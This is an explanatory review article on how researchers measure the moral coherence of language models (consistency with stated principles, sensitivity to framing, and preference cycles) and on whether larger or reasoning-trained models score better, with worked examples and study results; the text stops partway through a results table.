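# Whether Scale and Reasoning Training Make Language Models More Morally Coherent

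## What moral coherence means and how it is compared across models

A large language model is a program that developers train first to predict text, using a vast amount of human writing, and then to answer requests. People ask these models moral questions, and organisations use them for work that involves moral decisions, such as triage and content moderation. Moral coherence is the degree to which a model's moral judgments are consistent with one another, whether or not they are right. A coherent model applies the principles it states, gives the same verdict when someone rewords a case without changing anything morally relevant, and ranks wrongs in a single order. Researchers disagree about whether models become more coherent as developers make them larger, release new versions or train them to reason before answering.

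John Rawls proposed that a person should work back and forth between general principles and judgments about particular cases, revising either until the two agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes this as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. Researchers who test a language model for coherence look for the conflicts this process is meant to remove.

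### Coherence, correctness and repetition

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) requires a coherent policy to keep its verdicts fixed while the morally relevant features of a situation stay fixed, and to be able to change them when those features change. UAB Reporter (2026), in an account of a *Nature* paper on testing moral competence, gives the example of lying to a spouse, which is usually wrong but usually fine as part of a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. A model can give perfectly repeatable answers and still be incoherent. If it always picks the first option, it gives the same answer each time it is asked the same question, but its choice reverses when the options are swapped and stays the same when the harm in the first option is made ten times worse.

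Real models can behave much like the first-option picker. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, a 2026 analysis of 13 models on six classical dilemmas, found their responses nearly interchangeable across dilemmas, with a correlation above 0.90. The paper treats this uniformity as a warning sign. A model might be applying one settled outlook everywhere, or the details of the case might hardly affect its output.

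Suppose a second model holds that the suffering of weak people does not count, and applies this view consistently in every case, in every wording, and in how it ranks all wrongs. It would pass any test of coherence, but nobody should take its advice. Critics of Rawls's method similarly argue that a person's beliefs can fit together and still be "coherent fiction". Someone who starts from the conviction that killing at random is a duty might reach a perfectly consistent view. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) therefore treats reasonable values and coherent values as separate requirements for trusting an autonomous agent.

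Coherence, which is measured by comparing a model's answers with each other, also differs from agreement with people, which is measured against a human sample. A model that matched majority opinion on every question would inherit any contradictions in the majority's views. A model can also set out rival ethical theories on request without being incoherent. For example, it can accurately report that a strict believer in moral rules may forbid a lie that a utilitarian, who judges acts by their outcomes, would recommend. *Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) therefore looks for contradictions only among answers that a model gives from within the same ethical stance.

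### Three measures applied to one patient

An example can introduce the main measures. Suppose a model endorses the principle "a doctor must never lie to a patient", and a researcher then asks it to judge four versions of a case.

| Version | What happens | The model's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A patient asks whether his scan is clear. It shows a tumour. The doctor says it is clear, to spare him distress. | Wrong |
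| 2 | The same events, with the doctor telling the story as "I". | Acceptable |
| 3 | As in version 1, except that the patient had earlier begged the doctor to keep any bad news from him. | Acceptable |
| 4 | The doctor declines to discuss the scan until a specialist has seen it. | Acceptable |

Principle-verdict consistency is agreement between the moral principles a model states and its verdicts on particular cases. The model's verdicts on versions 2 and 3 contradict its principle, which allows no exceptions, because the doctor lies in both and the model judges both lies acceptable. Its verdict on version 4 does not contradict the principle, because declining to answer is not lying. *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (Nunes, Almeida and colleagues, 2024), an early study of this kind, compared the values that GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 endorsed on a questionnaire with their judgments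 of concrete violations, and called the conflicts hypocrisy. A high score means little when the stated principles are vague. If the model had said only that lying to patients is "usually" wrong, hardly any single verdict could have contradicted it.

Framing susceptibility is the tendency of a verdict to change when a case is reworded without any morally relevant change. Here, only the different verdicts on versions 1 and 2 count as framing susceptibility. The model also judges versions 1 and 3 differently, which breaks the stated principle, but the patient's own wishes are a plausible reason for the difference, so it is not a framing failure. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) tests consistency more broadly, comparing answers across paraphrases, related questions on a topic, multiple-choice and open-ended formats, and translations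 into several languages. All such tests require someone to decide which features matter morally. This is easy for punctuation but harder for a switch from third person to first, because readers often take a narrator's voice as a clue to how far to trust the story.

To test transitivity, the researcher asks the model which of two versions is worse, because separate verdicts of "wrong" and "acceptable" cannot reveal a cycle. Suppose the model ranks version 1 as worse than version 3, because the patient in version 1 never asked for protection. It ranks version 3 as worse than version 4, because a lie is worse than a delay. Then it ranks version 4 as worse than version 1, because suspense is crueller than a kind word. Each answer has some reason behind it, but together they form a preference cycle that no ranking can fit. If *u* stands for the wrongness of an act, the answers require *u*(1) >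 *u*(3) > *u*(4) > *u*(1), which is impossible.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) treats transitivity as a minimum condition for weighing one value against another. Transitivity alone does not show that a model weighs values, because a model that ranked wrongs in alphabetical order would also be transitive.

The measures can also change independently. If a newer model judged version 2 "wrong", the framing failure would disappear, but the cycle and the clash over version 3 would remain. Anyone who reports that models have become more coherent therefore has to say which measure they used.

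### What changes from one model to another

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. Scale means the number of parameters, unless a study measures it by the amount of computation used in training. Nokhiz and colleagues tested models with about 7 billion to about 20 billion parameters. Developers of the leading commercial models often don't disclose the count, so researchers compare product tiers instead. For example, Ajayi and colleagues compared the nano, mini and standard forms of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Successive versions, or releases, of a model can differ in size, data and training method all at once, which makes it hard to say what caused a difference between them.

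Developers first train a language model to predict text, which produces a base model. They then instruction-tune it by training it on requests paired with good answers, usually adding feedback from human or automated raters. Instruction tuning alone can change coherence, but studies conflict on the direction. Moore and colleagues found base models more consistent than fine-tuned ones. Ajayi and colleagues tested whether a preference holds up as the reason for it gets stronger, and found a base model the least coherent of 16 configurations. Both results may well be right, since the two studies used different measures and different generations of models.

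A reasoning-trained model has gone through a further stage of training. Developers typically give it problems with checkable answers, let it write out intermediate steps, and reward the attempts that succeed. This reinforcement learning changes the model's weights. Thinking mode is a setting that leaves the weights unchanged and makes a model write intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. The trace becomes part of the input from which the model produces its answer.

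Reasoning training and letting a model write out its reasoning before it answers are different interventions, and a careless comparison confuses their effects. If a reasoning-trained model with thinking switched on gives steadier verdicts than the ordinary model it was built from, the cause could be the new weights or the text it wrote first. When the reasoning-trained model is tested again with thinking switched off, any advantage that remains over the ordinary model comes from the weights. Any further gain with thinking switched on comes from writing the trace.

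Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, isolated the effect of thinking mode by keeping the weights of five models fixed and changing only each provider's thinking setting. The amount of reasoning still varied between models. The average reasoning trace ran from 33 tokens (words or pieces of words) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 2,639 for Qwen3.5, and the lowest setting for Gemini 3 Flash still allows a little reasoning. Each model can therefore be compared with itself across settings, but the five cannot be reliably ranked by how much thinking helps them.

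### Flip rates and the noise floor

The flip rate is the share of cases in which a model's verdict changes between two versions of a question. Some of these changes can be due to chance, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and can give different verdicts on the same question. The noise floor is the rate at which a model changes its verdict when the identical question is repeated. If a model flips on 8% of reworded cases and on 8% of cases repeated word for word, the rewording had no measurable effect on the flip rate.

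van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, show how much depends on this. They took 2,939 personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum, put each to four models three times unaltered, and then made small edits, such as a change in the weather. The edits flipped 7.3% of GPT-4.1's verdicts and 8.2% of DeepSeek V3's, which looks like a tie. But GPT-4.1 had disagreed with itself on 3.9% of the unaltered dilemmas and DeepSeek V3 on 13.4%. Retelling the dilemmas from another point of view flipped 17.2% and 27.0%, well above either floor.

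Their floor overstates how often chance alone would flip a verdict, because it counts a dilemma as unstable if any of three runs differs, whereas the flip rate compares one new answer with the majority of three. If only two verdicts were possible, chance would make a single answer differ between a third and two thirds as often as the floor suggests, or roughly 4% to 9% of the time for DeepSeek V3. Its 8.2% flip rate could therefore be due to chance, while GPT-4.1's 7.3% probably reflects a small but real effect of the edits.

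Other researchers handle noise differently. Libert and colleagues give a model each of five paraphrases 100 times and subtract the variation expected from sampling alone. For a model that takes an action half the time, that variation has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) reports a complete second run of the unaltered questions. On triage choices, results differed between the two runs by an average of 1.1 percentage points, compared with shifts of 15.0 points when the prompt contained an attempt at influence. Small differences are harder to distinguish from noise in small studies. Madur made three identical calls per question and found that verdicts varied on 0 to 7 of 100 scenarios, depending on the model and setting, so a difference of two or three verdicts in that study would mean little.

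### Two expectations about larger and reasoning models

Moral consistency may improve with general capability. A more capable model is better at recognising that two passages describe the same events, so rewording should sway it less. It is also better at recognising that a case falls under a rule, and if it reasons first, it can recall the rule before answering. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) argues that coherent preferences emerge with scale.

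The rival expectation is based on the training material. Human moral writing includes sermons, court judgments, seminar papers and online family quarrels, which contradict one another. A model can predict all of it well without reconciling the contradictions. Wasson and colleagues point out that nothing in the goal of predicting the next word requires a model to weigh the values at stake. Even specialists are inconsistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2015 study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman in which the order and framing of cases affected professional philosophers' judgments, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect.

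A model that is better at imitating such material might reproduce its contradictions more faithfully. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which larger models matched human moral and political values more closely, and other work in which models tailored their justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a similar warning from Haas and colleagues that a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives. Extra reasoning does not necessarily help either. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) reports that models' errors become less consistent as their reasoning gets longer, across a range of tasks that are mostly not moral.

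Defenders of the capability view can reply that the internet is also full of bad arithmetic, yet larger models still do arithmetic better. This reply is good but limited, because developers can check sums and reward right answers. A contradiction between two moral verdicts is noticed only when someone compares them, and people may not agree on which verdict to give up.

If capability brings coherence, larger models should improve on contested and uncontested subjects alike, including on cases that were not in their training data. A rising score is weak evidence of this when the test cases were in the training data (contamination) or when most models already score near the maximum (saturation). If models mainly imitate, improvement should stall on subjects where people disagree. Moore and colleagues found models more consistent about Thanksgiving than about euthanasia, which fits the imitation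 view, though questions about euthanasia may be harder. Both views could be partly right, since a model might stop reacting to changes of wording and still give contradictory answers about euthanasia.

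## Preference cycles in small and large models

Mazeika and colleagues found that preference cycles become rare as models become more capable, which is the best-known evidence that coherence grows with scale. They studied preferences of every kind, including those about kayaks and interest rates. Researchers who later tested moral judgments alone found rankings that were often weak and that changed when two options swapped places.

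### A ranking of 500 outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues compiled 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world. They showed a model two at a time, labelled A and B, and asked which it would prefer, allowing only a one-letter answer. They usually asked each question ten times, then ten more times with the two outcomes swapped, because many models favour one letter. They pooled the answers into a probability for each pair, so a model that chose one outcome in 18 of 20 answers, for example, would prefer it with a probability of 0.9.

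They then checked whether a single scale could account for these choices. They used a Thurstonian model, a statistical method for analysing paired comparisons, which gives each outcome an average utility *μ* and a variance *σ*². The variance represents how much the outcome's value seems to fluctuate from one answer to the next. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)) ),

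where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Two outcomes with the same average utility get a probability of 0.5. As the gap between them grows relative to the fluctuation, the probability approaches 1. The researchers fitted the utilities to some of a model's choices and used them to predict the rest. Accurate predictions mean that one ranking describes most of what the model chose.

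The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about, so the researchers focused on pairs whose utilities looked close and on outcomes they had rarely compared. To measure transitivity, they drew random sets of three outcomes and calculated how likely each model was to produce a cycle.

The paper gives the number of models as 23 in one place but lists 33 in an appendix. The list runs from a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters to a Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion, and includes commercial models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The charts order the models by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects, rather than by parameter count. The claim about scale is therefore a claim about capability, since a recent small model that does well on the exam ranks above an older one with more parameters.

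Models with higher exam scores chose more decisively, and the utilities fitted to some of their choices predicted the rest more accurately. The probability of a preference cycle fell sharply as scores rose, to below 1% in the largest models.

Mazeika and colleagues do not say how many of the 500 outcomes are moral. Of the 20 examples they print, perhaps four clearly concern other people's welfare or rights: a fall in global poverty, an asteroid strike, a national carbon tax, and citizenship for some AIs in Japan. The others include receiving a horse, receiving $10 and becoming a fry cook at McDonald's. Mazeika and colleagues also asked what the model would prefer rather than what is morally worse.

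If one outcome in five was moral, all three outcomes in a random set would be moral 0.8% of the time. Even if a model chose between moral outcomes at random, those sets would add only 0.2 percentage points to its overall cycle rate. A model could therefore have an overall rate below 1% and still be fairly inconsistent among moral outcomes, especially if it ranks them all well above or well below the rest.

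### What a low cycle rate can show

Three outcomes form three pairs, and a model can choose either outcome in each pair, so there are eight possible patterns of choice. Six of them correspond to the six ways to rank three outcomes, and the other two are cycles. A model that chose by coin toss would therefore produce a cycle 25% of the time.

Now suppose that a model does have a fixed ranking, A over B over C, but answers each question against it with probability *e*, independently of the other questions. There are two ways to get a cycle:

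- It gets only the A–C pair wrong, with probability *e*(1 − *e*)².
- It gets the A–B and B–C pairs wrong and the A–C pair right, with probability *e*²(1 − *e*).

The sum simplifies to *e*(1 − *e*). An error rate of 20% gives a cycle rate of 16%, 10% gives 9%, and 1% gives just under 1%. At 50%, the model is choosing at random and the cycle rate is 25%.

Greater decisiveness alone could therefore produce the trend. If every model in the experiment had the same ranking, and the more capable ones followed it more reliably, cycle rates would still fall from near 25% to below 1%. Mazeika and colleagues did find that more capable models choose more decisively, so the fall in cycles may be partly the same finding measured again. The improvement in the utility fit has a similar weakness. When a model is almost evenly split on a pair, chance can decide which outcome it picks more often, so an indecisive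 model is harder to predict even if it has a ranking.

Decisiveness alone, however, would not produce a low rate of cycles. A model that settled each pair by a single coin toss and never changed its answer would be completely decisive, but a quarter of its triples would still be cycles. The low rate in the largest models rules this out. Their choices lie close to a single ranking, at least over the whole mixture of outcomes. It is still uncertain whether the small models had no ranking or had one and followed it badly.

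Some of the small models' cycles may also come from a tendency to answer with one letter. A model that always answers "A" appears evenly split on every pair once the researchers pool both orders of the options. Mazeika and colleagues found that this tendency becomes rare in larger models, and they interpret it as a way of expressing indifference when the prompt allows no neutral answer. GPT-4o, for example, answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it consistently chose the money when the sum rose to $10,000 and the car when the sum fell to $1,000. This is good evidence of indifference in GPT-4o, but the interpretation is less convincing for a small model that answers "A" to nearly everything, since that model may not be responding to the outcomes.

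Their lottery experiment is a better argument for a real change in structure. More capable models assigned a lottery a utility closer to the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their chances. This is a stricter test than transitivity because it depends on the size of the gaps between outcomes as well as their order. But noise in the utilities would also increase this difference, so decisiveness could explain part of the trend too.

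The formula assumes all errors are equally likely, but models err more often when comparing outcomes of similar value. Suppose a model errs 10% of the time on A against B and on B against C, but only 1% of the time on A against C. Its average error rate is 7%, yet it produces cycles only 1.8% of the time. Most of its errors swap two adjacent outcomes, which produces a different ranking but no cycle. A model can therefore change its answers fairly often and still have few cycles.

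Nor does a low rate say anything about the quality of the ranking, since even alphabetical order produces no cycles.

### Newer models and neutral answers

Psychologists face the same difficulty with human subjects, since anyone who answers a long series of questions will sometimes contradict themselves. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argue in *Transitivity of Preferences* that claiming individual people have intransitive preferences requires evidence beyond a reasonable doubt, and that the existing evidence falls short.

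In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) applied this standard to ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. The models made 60,000 choices between gambles, such as a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00 against an 8 in 24 chance of winning $4.75. The researchers counted a violation only when a statistical model that permits cycles fitted the choices about three times better than one that forbids them. They found only 11 violations, all in chat or instruct versions rather than base models. This supports the idea that small models can have a preference order that noise obscures. But the gambles are not moral choices, and a simple rule such as "take the bigger prize" is enough to rank them.

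More recent small models also do well on the procedure that Mazeika and colleagues introduced. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) repeated it on seven newer models. The options were policy proposals and outcomes in which some number of people of a given religion or nationality, or animals of a given species, survive. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices on average, and the models passed the researchers' transitivity checks. Qwen3.5 9B, with 9 billion parameters, reached 93.6%, about the same as the much larger DeepSeek V3.2 at 93.4%. Every model averaged between 93% and 96%, which left little room for a size trend to appear. Ajayi and colleagues instead tested how preferences respond to stronger reasons, and found that coherence did not rise steadily with size within the GPT-5.4 family.

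Zhou and Ackerman also tested whether the rankings influence anything besides forced-choice answers. They told models that if their essay, grant proposal, incident report or translation won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When models were urged to do well, judges preferred their work 76.8% of the time. A ranking can therefore be very regular and still have no detectable effect on how well a model works.

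Forcing a choice may create some of the order in models' preferences. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) re-examined the finding that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others. The researchers also found a hierarchy of countries when they used a four-point scale that forced a choice. When they added a neutral option, GPT-4o consistently valued the lives equally. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that many of 24 models often answered "equal preference" or "depends" when the prompt allowed it. Such answers made up between 48% and 100% of a model's responses when researchers asked about its general value preferences.

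A model that values all lives equally is coherent, arguably more so than one that ranks nationalities. But if it must choose, it has to break the tie somehow. Breaking ties at random would produce cycles, while a stable rule, such as choosing the country that the training data mentions more often, would produce a ranking without cycles, even though the model otherwise treats the options as equal. A fall in cycles could therefore mean that larger models break ties more systematically.

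### Seven kinds of moral violation

Wasson and colleagues tested moral judgments directly in 2026. They used seven principles from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of the values people appeal to. The principles were physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each principle, a one-sentence scene showed someone violating it. In one block, for example, a boy throws rocks at cows, a student copies a classmate's exam answers, and a former US general says publicly that he would never buy an American product. The model was given two scenes and answered "1" or "2" to indicate which was morally worse.

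The researchers built six blocks of seven scenes, running from the most severe violations to the mildest. The seven scenes in a block form 21 pairs, and the researchers presented every pair in both orders. This gave 12 sets of 21 judgments for each model, or 60 sets across the five models.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token before it picks one, so the researchers read the probabilities of "1" and "2" directly instead of asking the same question many times. If a model gave "1" a probability of 0.7, they treated this as a 70% tendency to judge the first situation worse. This method removes sampling noise, but it assumes that the first token represents the model's judgment. Models that can elaborate before they answer sometimes reach a different conclusion.

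A probability of 0.7 can fit a ranking loosely or strictly, so Wasson and colleagues applied three definitions of transitive choice:

- **The weak utility model** requires a single ranking such that, on every pair, the model favours the higher-ranked violation as the worse one at least half the time.
- **The high certainty model** requires the same, but at least 90% of the time on every pair.
- **The general random utility model** allows several rankings. It treats the model as if it drew one ranking at random for each judgment, and requires some mixture of rankings to reproduce all 21 probabilities.

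The mixture definition can be harder to satisfy than the weak one. Suppose a model always judges *x* worse than *y*, and always judges *y* worse than *z*. Every ranking in the mixture must then rank *x* as worse than *z*, so the model must always judge it so. If it does so only half the time, no mixture fits, although the weak utility model still does.

| Model | Weak utility (of 12 sets) | High certainty (of 12) | Mixture of rankings (of 12) | Same result in both orders (of 6 blocks) |
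|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All five | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 | 4 of 30 |

GPT-5.2 was the only model whose choices often followed a ranking with high certainty. DeepSeek V3.2's choices followed a ranking almost as often, but never with high certainty across all 21 pairs.

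These counts look much worse than a cycle rate below 1%, partly because a single cycle among a set's 35 triples fails the whole set. If 1% of triples were cycles, independently of each other, about 30% of sets would fail. Wasson and colleagues report 39 cycles among 2,100 triples, or 1.9%, and only 2 among GPT-5.2's 420 triples. All five models are far from random. A model that settled each pair by tossing a coin would average almost nine cycles per set and satisfy the weak utility model in about one set in 400.

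Both of GPT-5.2's cycles involved the same three scenes: a staff member interrupts a mayor's speech, a boy tells a woman that she looks like her overweight bulldog, and the general refuses to buy American. DeepSeek V3.2 also produced a cycle on these scenes in both answer orders. Because the cycle appears in both orders, it looks like a real conflict between judgments rather than a preference for one answer position.

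The effect of reversing the order is the more serious problem. Swapping the two situations in each pair changed the model's ranking or its cycles in 26 of 30 comparisons. Some changes were small. In the most severe block, GPT-5.2 only exchanged authority and sanctity, which were neighbours in its ranking. Others were drastic. In the fourth block, Grok 4.1 Fast ranked physical care as the worst violation in one order and the second-mildest in the other. Of the four unchanged results, two were complete rankings, both from GPT-5.2, and two were cycles.

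Gemini 2.5 Flash twice gave rankings that were almost the reverse of each other. Position bias could cause this. If the researchers listed the seven principles in a fixed sequence when they formed the pairs, a model that always answered "1" would satisfy all three definitions perfectly with the options in one order and produce the reverse ranking with the options swapped. Some of the 36 successes may therefore reflect position bias rather than moral rankings.

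Rankings also differed between blocks, but this is not necessarily incoherent. The scenes differ, so a model may reasonably consider disloyalty worse than disrespect in one case and milder in another. Scenes within a block also differ in severity. Human raters judged the physical-care violation worse than the loyalty violation in all six blocks, so a model that puts physical care near the top may be responding to how bad the particular acts are, without ranking the principles.

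Wasson and colleagues ran all five models with reasoning off because they needed the probabilities of an immediate answer. They did not compare different sizes of the same model family, and they tested no very small models. Their study therefore limits the claim of Mazeika and colleagues but does not refute the trend they reported. It provides good evidence that capable models often lack a firm ranking of moral wrongs when they answer immediately. Smaller models might do even worse, in which case the trend would also hold for moral judgments.

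### How averaging creates a ranking

To find a model's overall moral priorities, researchers usually average its answers across many cases. Wasson and colleagues show that this can produce a ranking that no individual set of answers contains. A small example with invented numbers shows how. Each entry is the probability that the model judges one violation worse than another.

| | A worse than B | B worse than C | A worse than C |
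|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Set 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

In set 1, the model judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, which is a cycle. Set 2 contains the opposite cycle. The averages give a ranking of A, then B, then C, even though neither set has one.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged the 12 sets for each model, four of the five models satisfied both the weak utility model and the mixture definition. All four put physical care first and loyalty last, much as most people do. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average met the mixture definition even though all 12 of its individual sets had failed it. For Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matches none of the rankings in the model's individual sets. Wasson and colleagues say the same of GPT-5.2, but their table shows its averaged ranking in both orders of its fourth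 block.

Mazeika and colleagues also average, but only over the two orders of the same pair of outcomes, not over different scenes that stand for the same principle. Averaging over order is a sensible way to cancel a preference for one answer letter. Still, someone who asks a model a question sees only one order, so the answers they get may not match a ranking that appears only after pooling.

In *The Staircase of Ethics*, Wu, Sheng and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 3,302 dilemmas that escalate over five steps. They labelled each available action with a moral value and calculated how often each model chose one value over another. DeepSeek-V3 chose care over sanctity in 59% of conflicts and sanctity over fairness in 57%, but care over fairness in only 52%. They found similar patterns in GPT-4o and several other models, and concluded that the preferences are non-transitive and that the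 models do not rely on stable moral principles.

These figures contain no cycle, because care still beats fairness and the ranking care, sanctity, fairness fits all three results. They do violate a stricter condition called strong stochastic transitivity, under which care should beat fairness at least as often as it beats sanctity, because fairness ranks lower. But the dilemmas that set care against fairness differ from those that set care against sanctity, and this alone could explain the narrow margin. Wu and colleagues did not compare models by size, so their results provide little evidence on whether larger models are more transitive.

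### Several rankings in one model

A model could also produce cycles by switching between rankings that are each coherent. For example, it might use the rankings *x* > *y* > *z*, *y* > *z* > *x*, and *z* > *x* > *y* equally often. Two of the three place *x* above *y*, two place *y* above *z*, and two place *z* above *x*, so the pooled answers form a cycle. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet described the same paradox in voting.

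*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this idea on seven open models. One task came from the Moral Machine, an experiment in which a runaway car must hit one of two people or groups. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Across all the models and tasks, violations of strong stochastic transitivity were larger than a single ranking with the same kind of noise on every item could explain. This held even when the researchers kept the wording and order of the options fixed.

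They then fitted a statistical model that allows up to five rankings, each with its own share of the answers. It often predicted held-out choices better than a single ranking did, and the gains on the Moral Machine were among the largest. The effective number of rankings on the Moral Machine ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. It was 2.6 for pooled human answers, which reflects differences between people and perhaps within individuals.

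This is compatible with Wasson and colleagues' finding that a mixture of rankings rarely fitted. They required a mixture to reproduce all 21 probabilities almost exactly, while Chawla and colleagues asked only whether several rankings predict better than one. A mixture can predict better than a single ranking and still fail the stricter test. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that errors correlated across items could look like several rankings, and that they have no independent evidence that the separate rankings exist inside the models.

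The results by size are mixed. Gemma 3 12B needed about two rankings for the Moral Machine and Gemma 4 31B needed one, which fits the claim that larger models are more coherent. But Gemma 4 is also a newer version, so size may not be the cause. The largest of the seven models, Qwen 3.6 35B, needed about 2.9 rankings, slightly more than the 2.4 needed by the smallest, OLMo 3 7B.

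## Whether preferences track the strength of a moral reason

A model's choices can fit a single ranking without following the reasons that make one outcome better than another. Ajayi and colleagues tested for this. If a model prefers A to B, it should still prefer A when A has more of whatever made it desirable. For example, someone who would rather relieve a stranger's headache than receive $10 should also choose relieving the stranger's migraine over the $10. The researchers found that models often fail this test, and that the largest of three related models did not do best. Both findings depend partly on how they scored the answers.

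### Building the ladders

The researchers started from the outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues compiled. They left out outcomes that differ only in an amount of money, all-or-nothing events such as the abolition of the US Electoral College, and changes with no agreed better direction, such as growth in the number of Hindus. For each remaining outcome, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse versions and three better ones, making a seven-step ladder with the original in the middle. One ladder starts with a person feeling a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes, reaches ordinary happiness at step 4, and ends with happiness more intense than anything the person has ever felt. When the outcome is bad, such as a recession, the ladder runs from the most severe version to the mildest, so step 7 is always the best.

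After human reviewers had picked out ladders for rewriting, GPT-5.5 audited 146 of them in three ways:

- It chose the better of two steps for all 21 pairs, in both orders. The researchers kept the 123 ladders on which it was right at least 95% of the time.
- It judged ten times, for each move up the ladder, whether only the intended property had changed. They kept 124 ladders.
- It ranked all seven steps from a shuffled list. They kept the 109 ladders that it ranked perfectly.

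One hundred ladders passed all three checks. The check for unintended changes was lenient. Under the researchers' statistical rule, a move counted as faulty only if GPT-5.5 objected all ten times, and a ladder failed only if at least four of its six moves were faulty. Only 9 of the 146 ladders passed outright, while 115 were inconclusive and stayed in, so many ladders may change more than one thing at a time. This matters little if the higher step is still better overall, which the other two checks were meant to ensure. But a model ran those checks too, and the researchers acknowledge that some neighbouring steps may be hard to tell apart.

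They then compared every step with 30 fixed statements on other subjects, such as "1 alligator is saved from death." They gave each model each pair 20 times, ten times in each order, for about 420,000 questions per model. Like Mazeika and colleagues, they asked what the model would prefer, not what was morally better. About a quarter of the ladders concern plainly moral subjects such as human well-being, animal lives, personal freedom and the moral status of AI. Another 29 concern US politics and 15 concern personal finances, so the overall scores measure responses to many kinds of reasons.

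### Curves that pass and curves that fail

Comparing one ladder with one fixed statement gives a curve of seven win rates, *p*₁ to *p*₇, where each is the share of trials in which the model chose the ladder's version. The curve passes if it never falls:

*p*₁ ≤ *p*₂ ≤ … ≤ *p*₇.

Strict monotonicity is the percentage of a model's 3,000 curves that pass. The invented curves below show how many times out of 20 a model might choose each step over saving the alligator.

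| Curve | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 0 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 18 | 20 | Passes |
| Reversal | 0 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 12 | 18 | 20 | Fails |
| Small dip | 0 | 0 | 4 | 12 | 18 | 17 | 20 | Fails |
| Always happiness | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | Passes |
| Always the letter "A" | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | Passes |

A measured curve from GLM-4.5 Hybrid, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, fails on this comparison. The model became less likely to choose happiness over the alligator when the happiness rose from mild to ordinary, and again when it rose from the happiest moment of a person's life to something even better.

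The reversal in the table produces a preference cycle if the model also prefers ordinary happiness to mild happiness when it compares them directly. The model usually chooses mild happiness over the alligator and the alligator over ordinary happiness, so no ranking would fit all three choices. The small dip does not produce a cycle, because steps 5 and 6 both beat the alligator easily. It violates only strong stochastic transitivity, the stricter condition on how often one option beats another. Ajayi and colleagues describe failures in general as cycles, but dips of this kind are not cycles. They define a measure of how many failures could be due to sampling noise, but their results tables don't include it.

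A curve fails if it falls even once, so a few errors can lower the score a lot. The average score across 16 configurations was 59.5%. If errors on the six moves were independent, a model could get that score with 92% of its moves in the right direction.

The researchers write that a coherent model should score near 100%, but no people took the test, so there is no human score for comparison. Wasson and colleagues cite research in which people's moral judgments were transitive under suitable statistical models. Transitivity in this sense is a weaker requirement than seven win rates that never fall.

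### Scores by size and thinking mode

Six of the models ran with reasoning both off and on.

| Model | Strict monotonicity, reasoning off (%) | Reasoning on (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 | +32.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 | +20.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Standard | 41.3 | 58.6 | +17.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 | +4.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Super (120 billion parameters) | 71.9 | 74.0 | +2.1 |
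| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 | −8.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0 | – | – |
| Ministral 3B | 58.2 | – | – |
| Mistral Small | – | 59.8 | – |
| GLM-4.5 Base | 10.1 | – | – |

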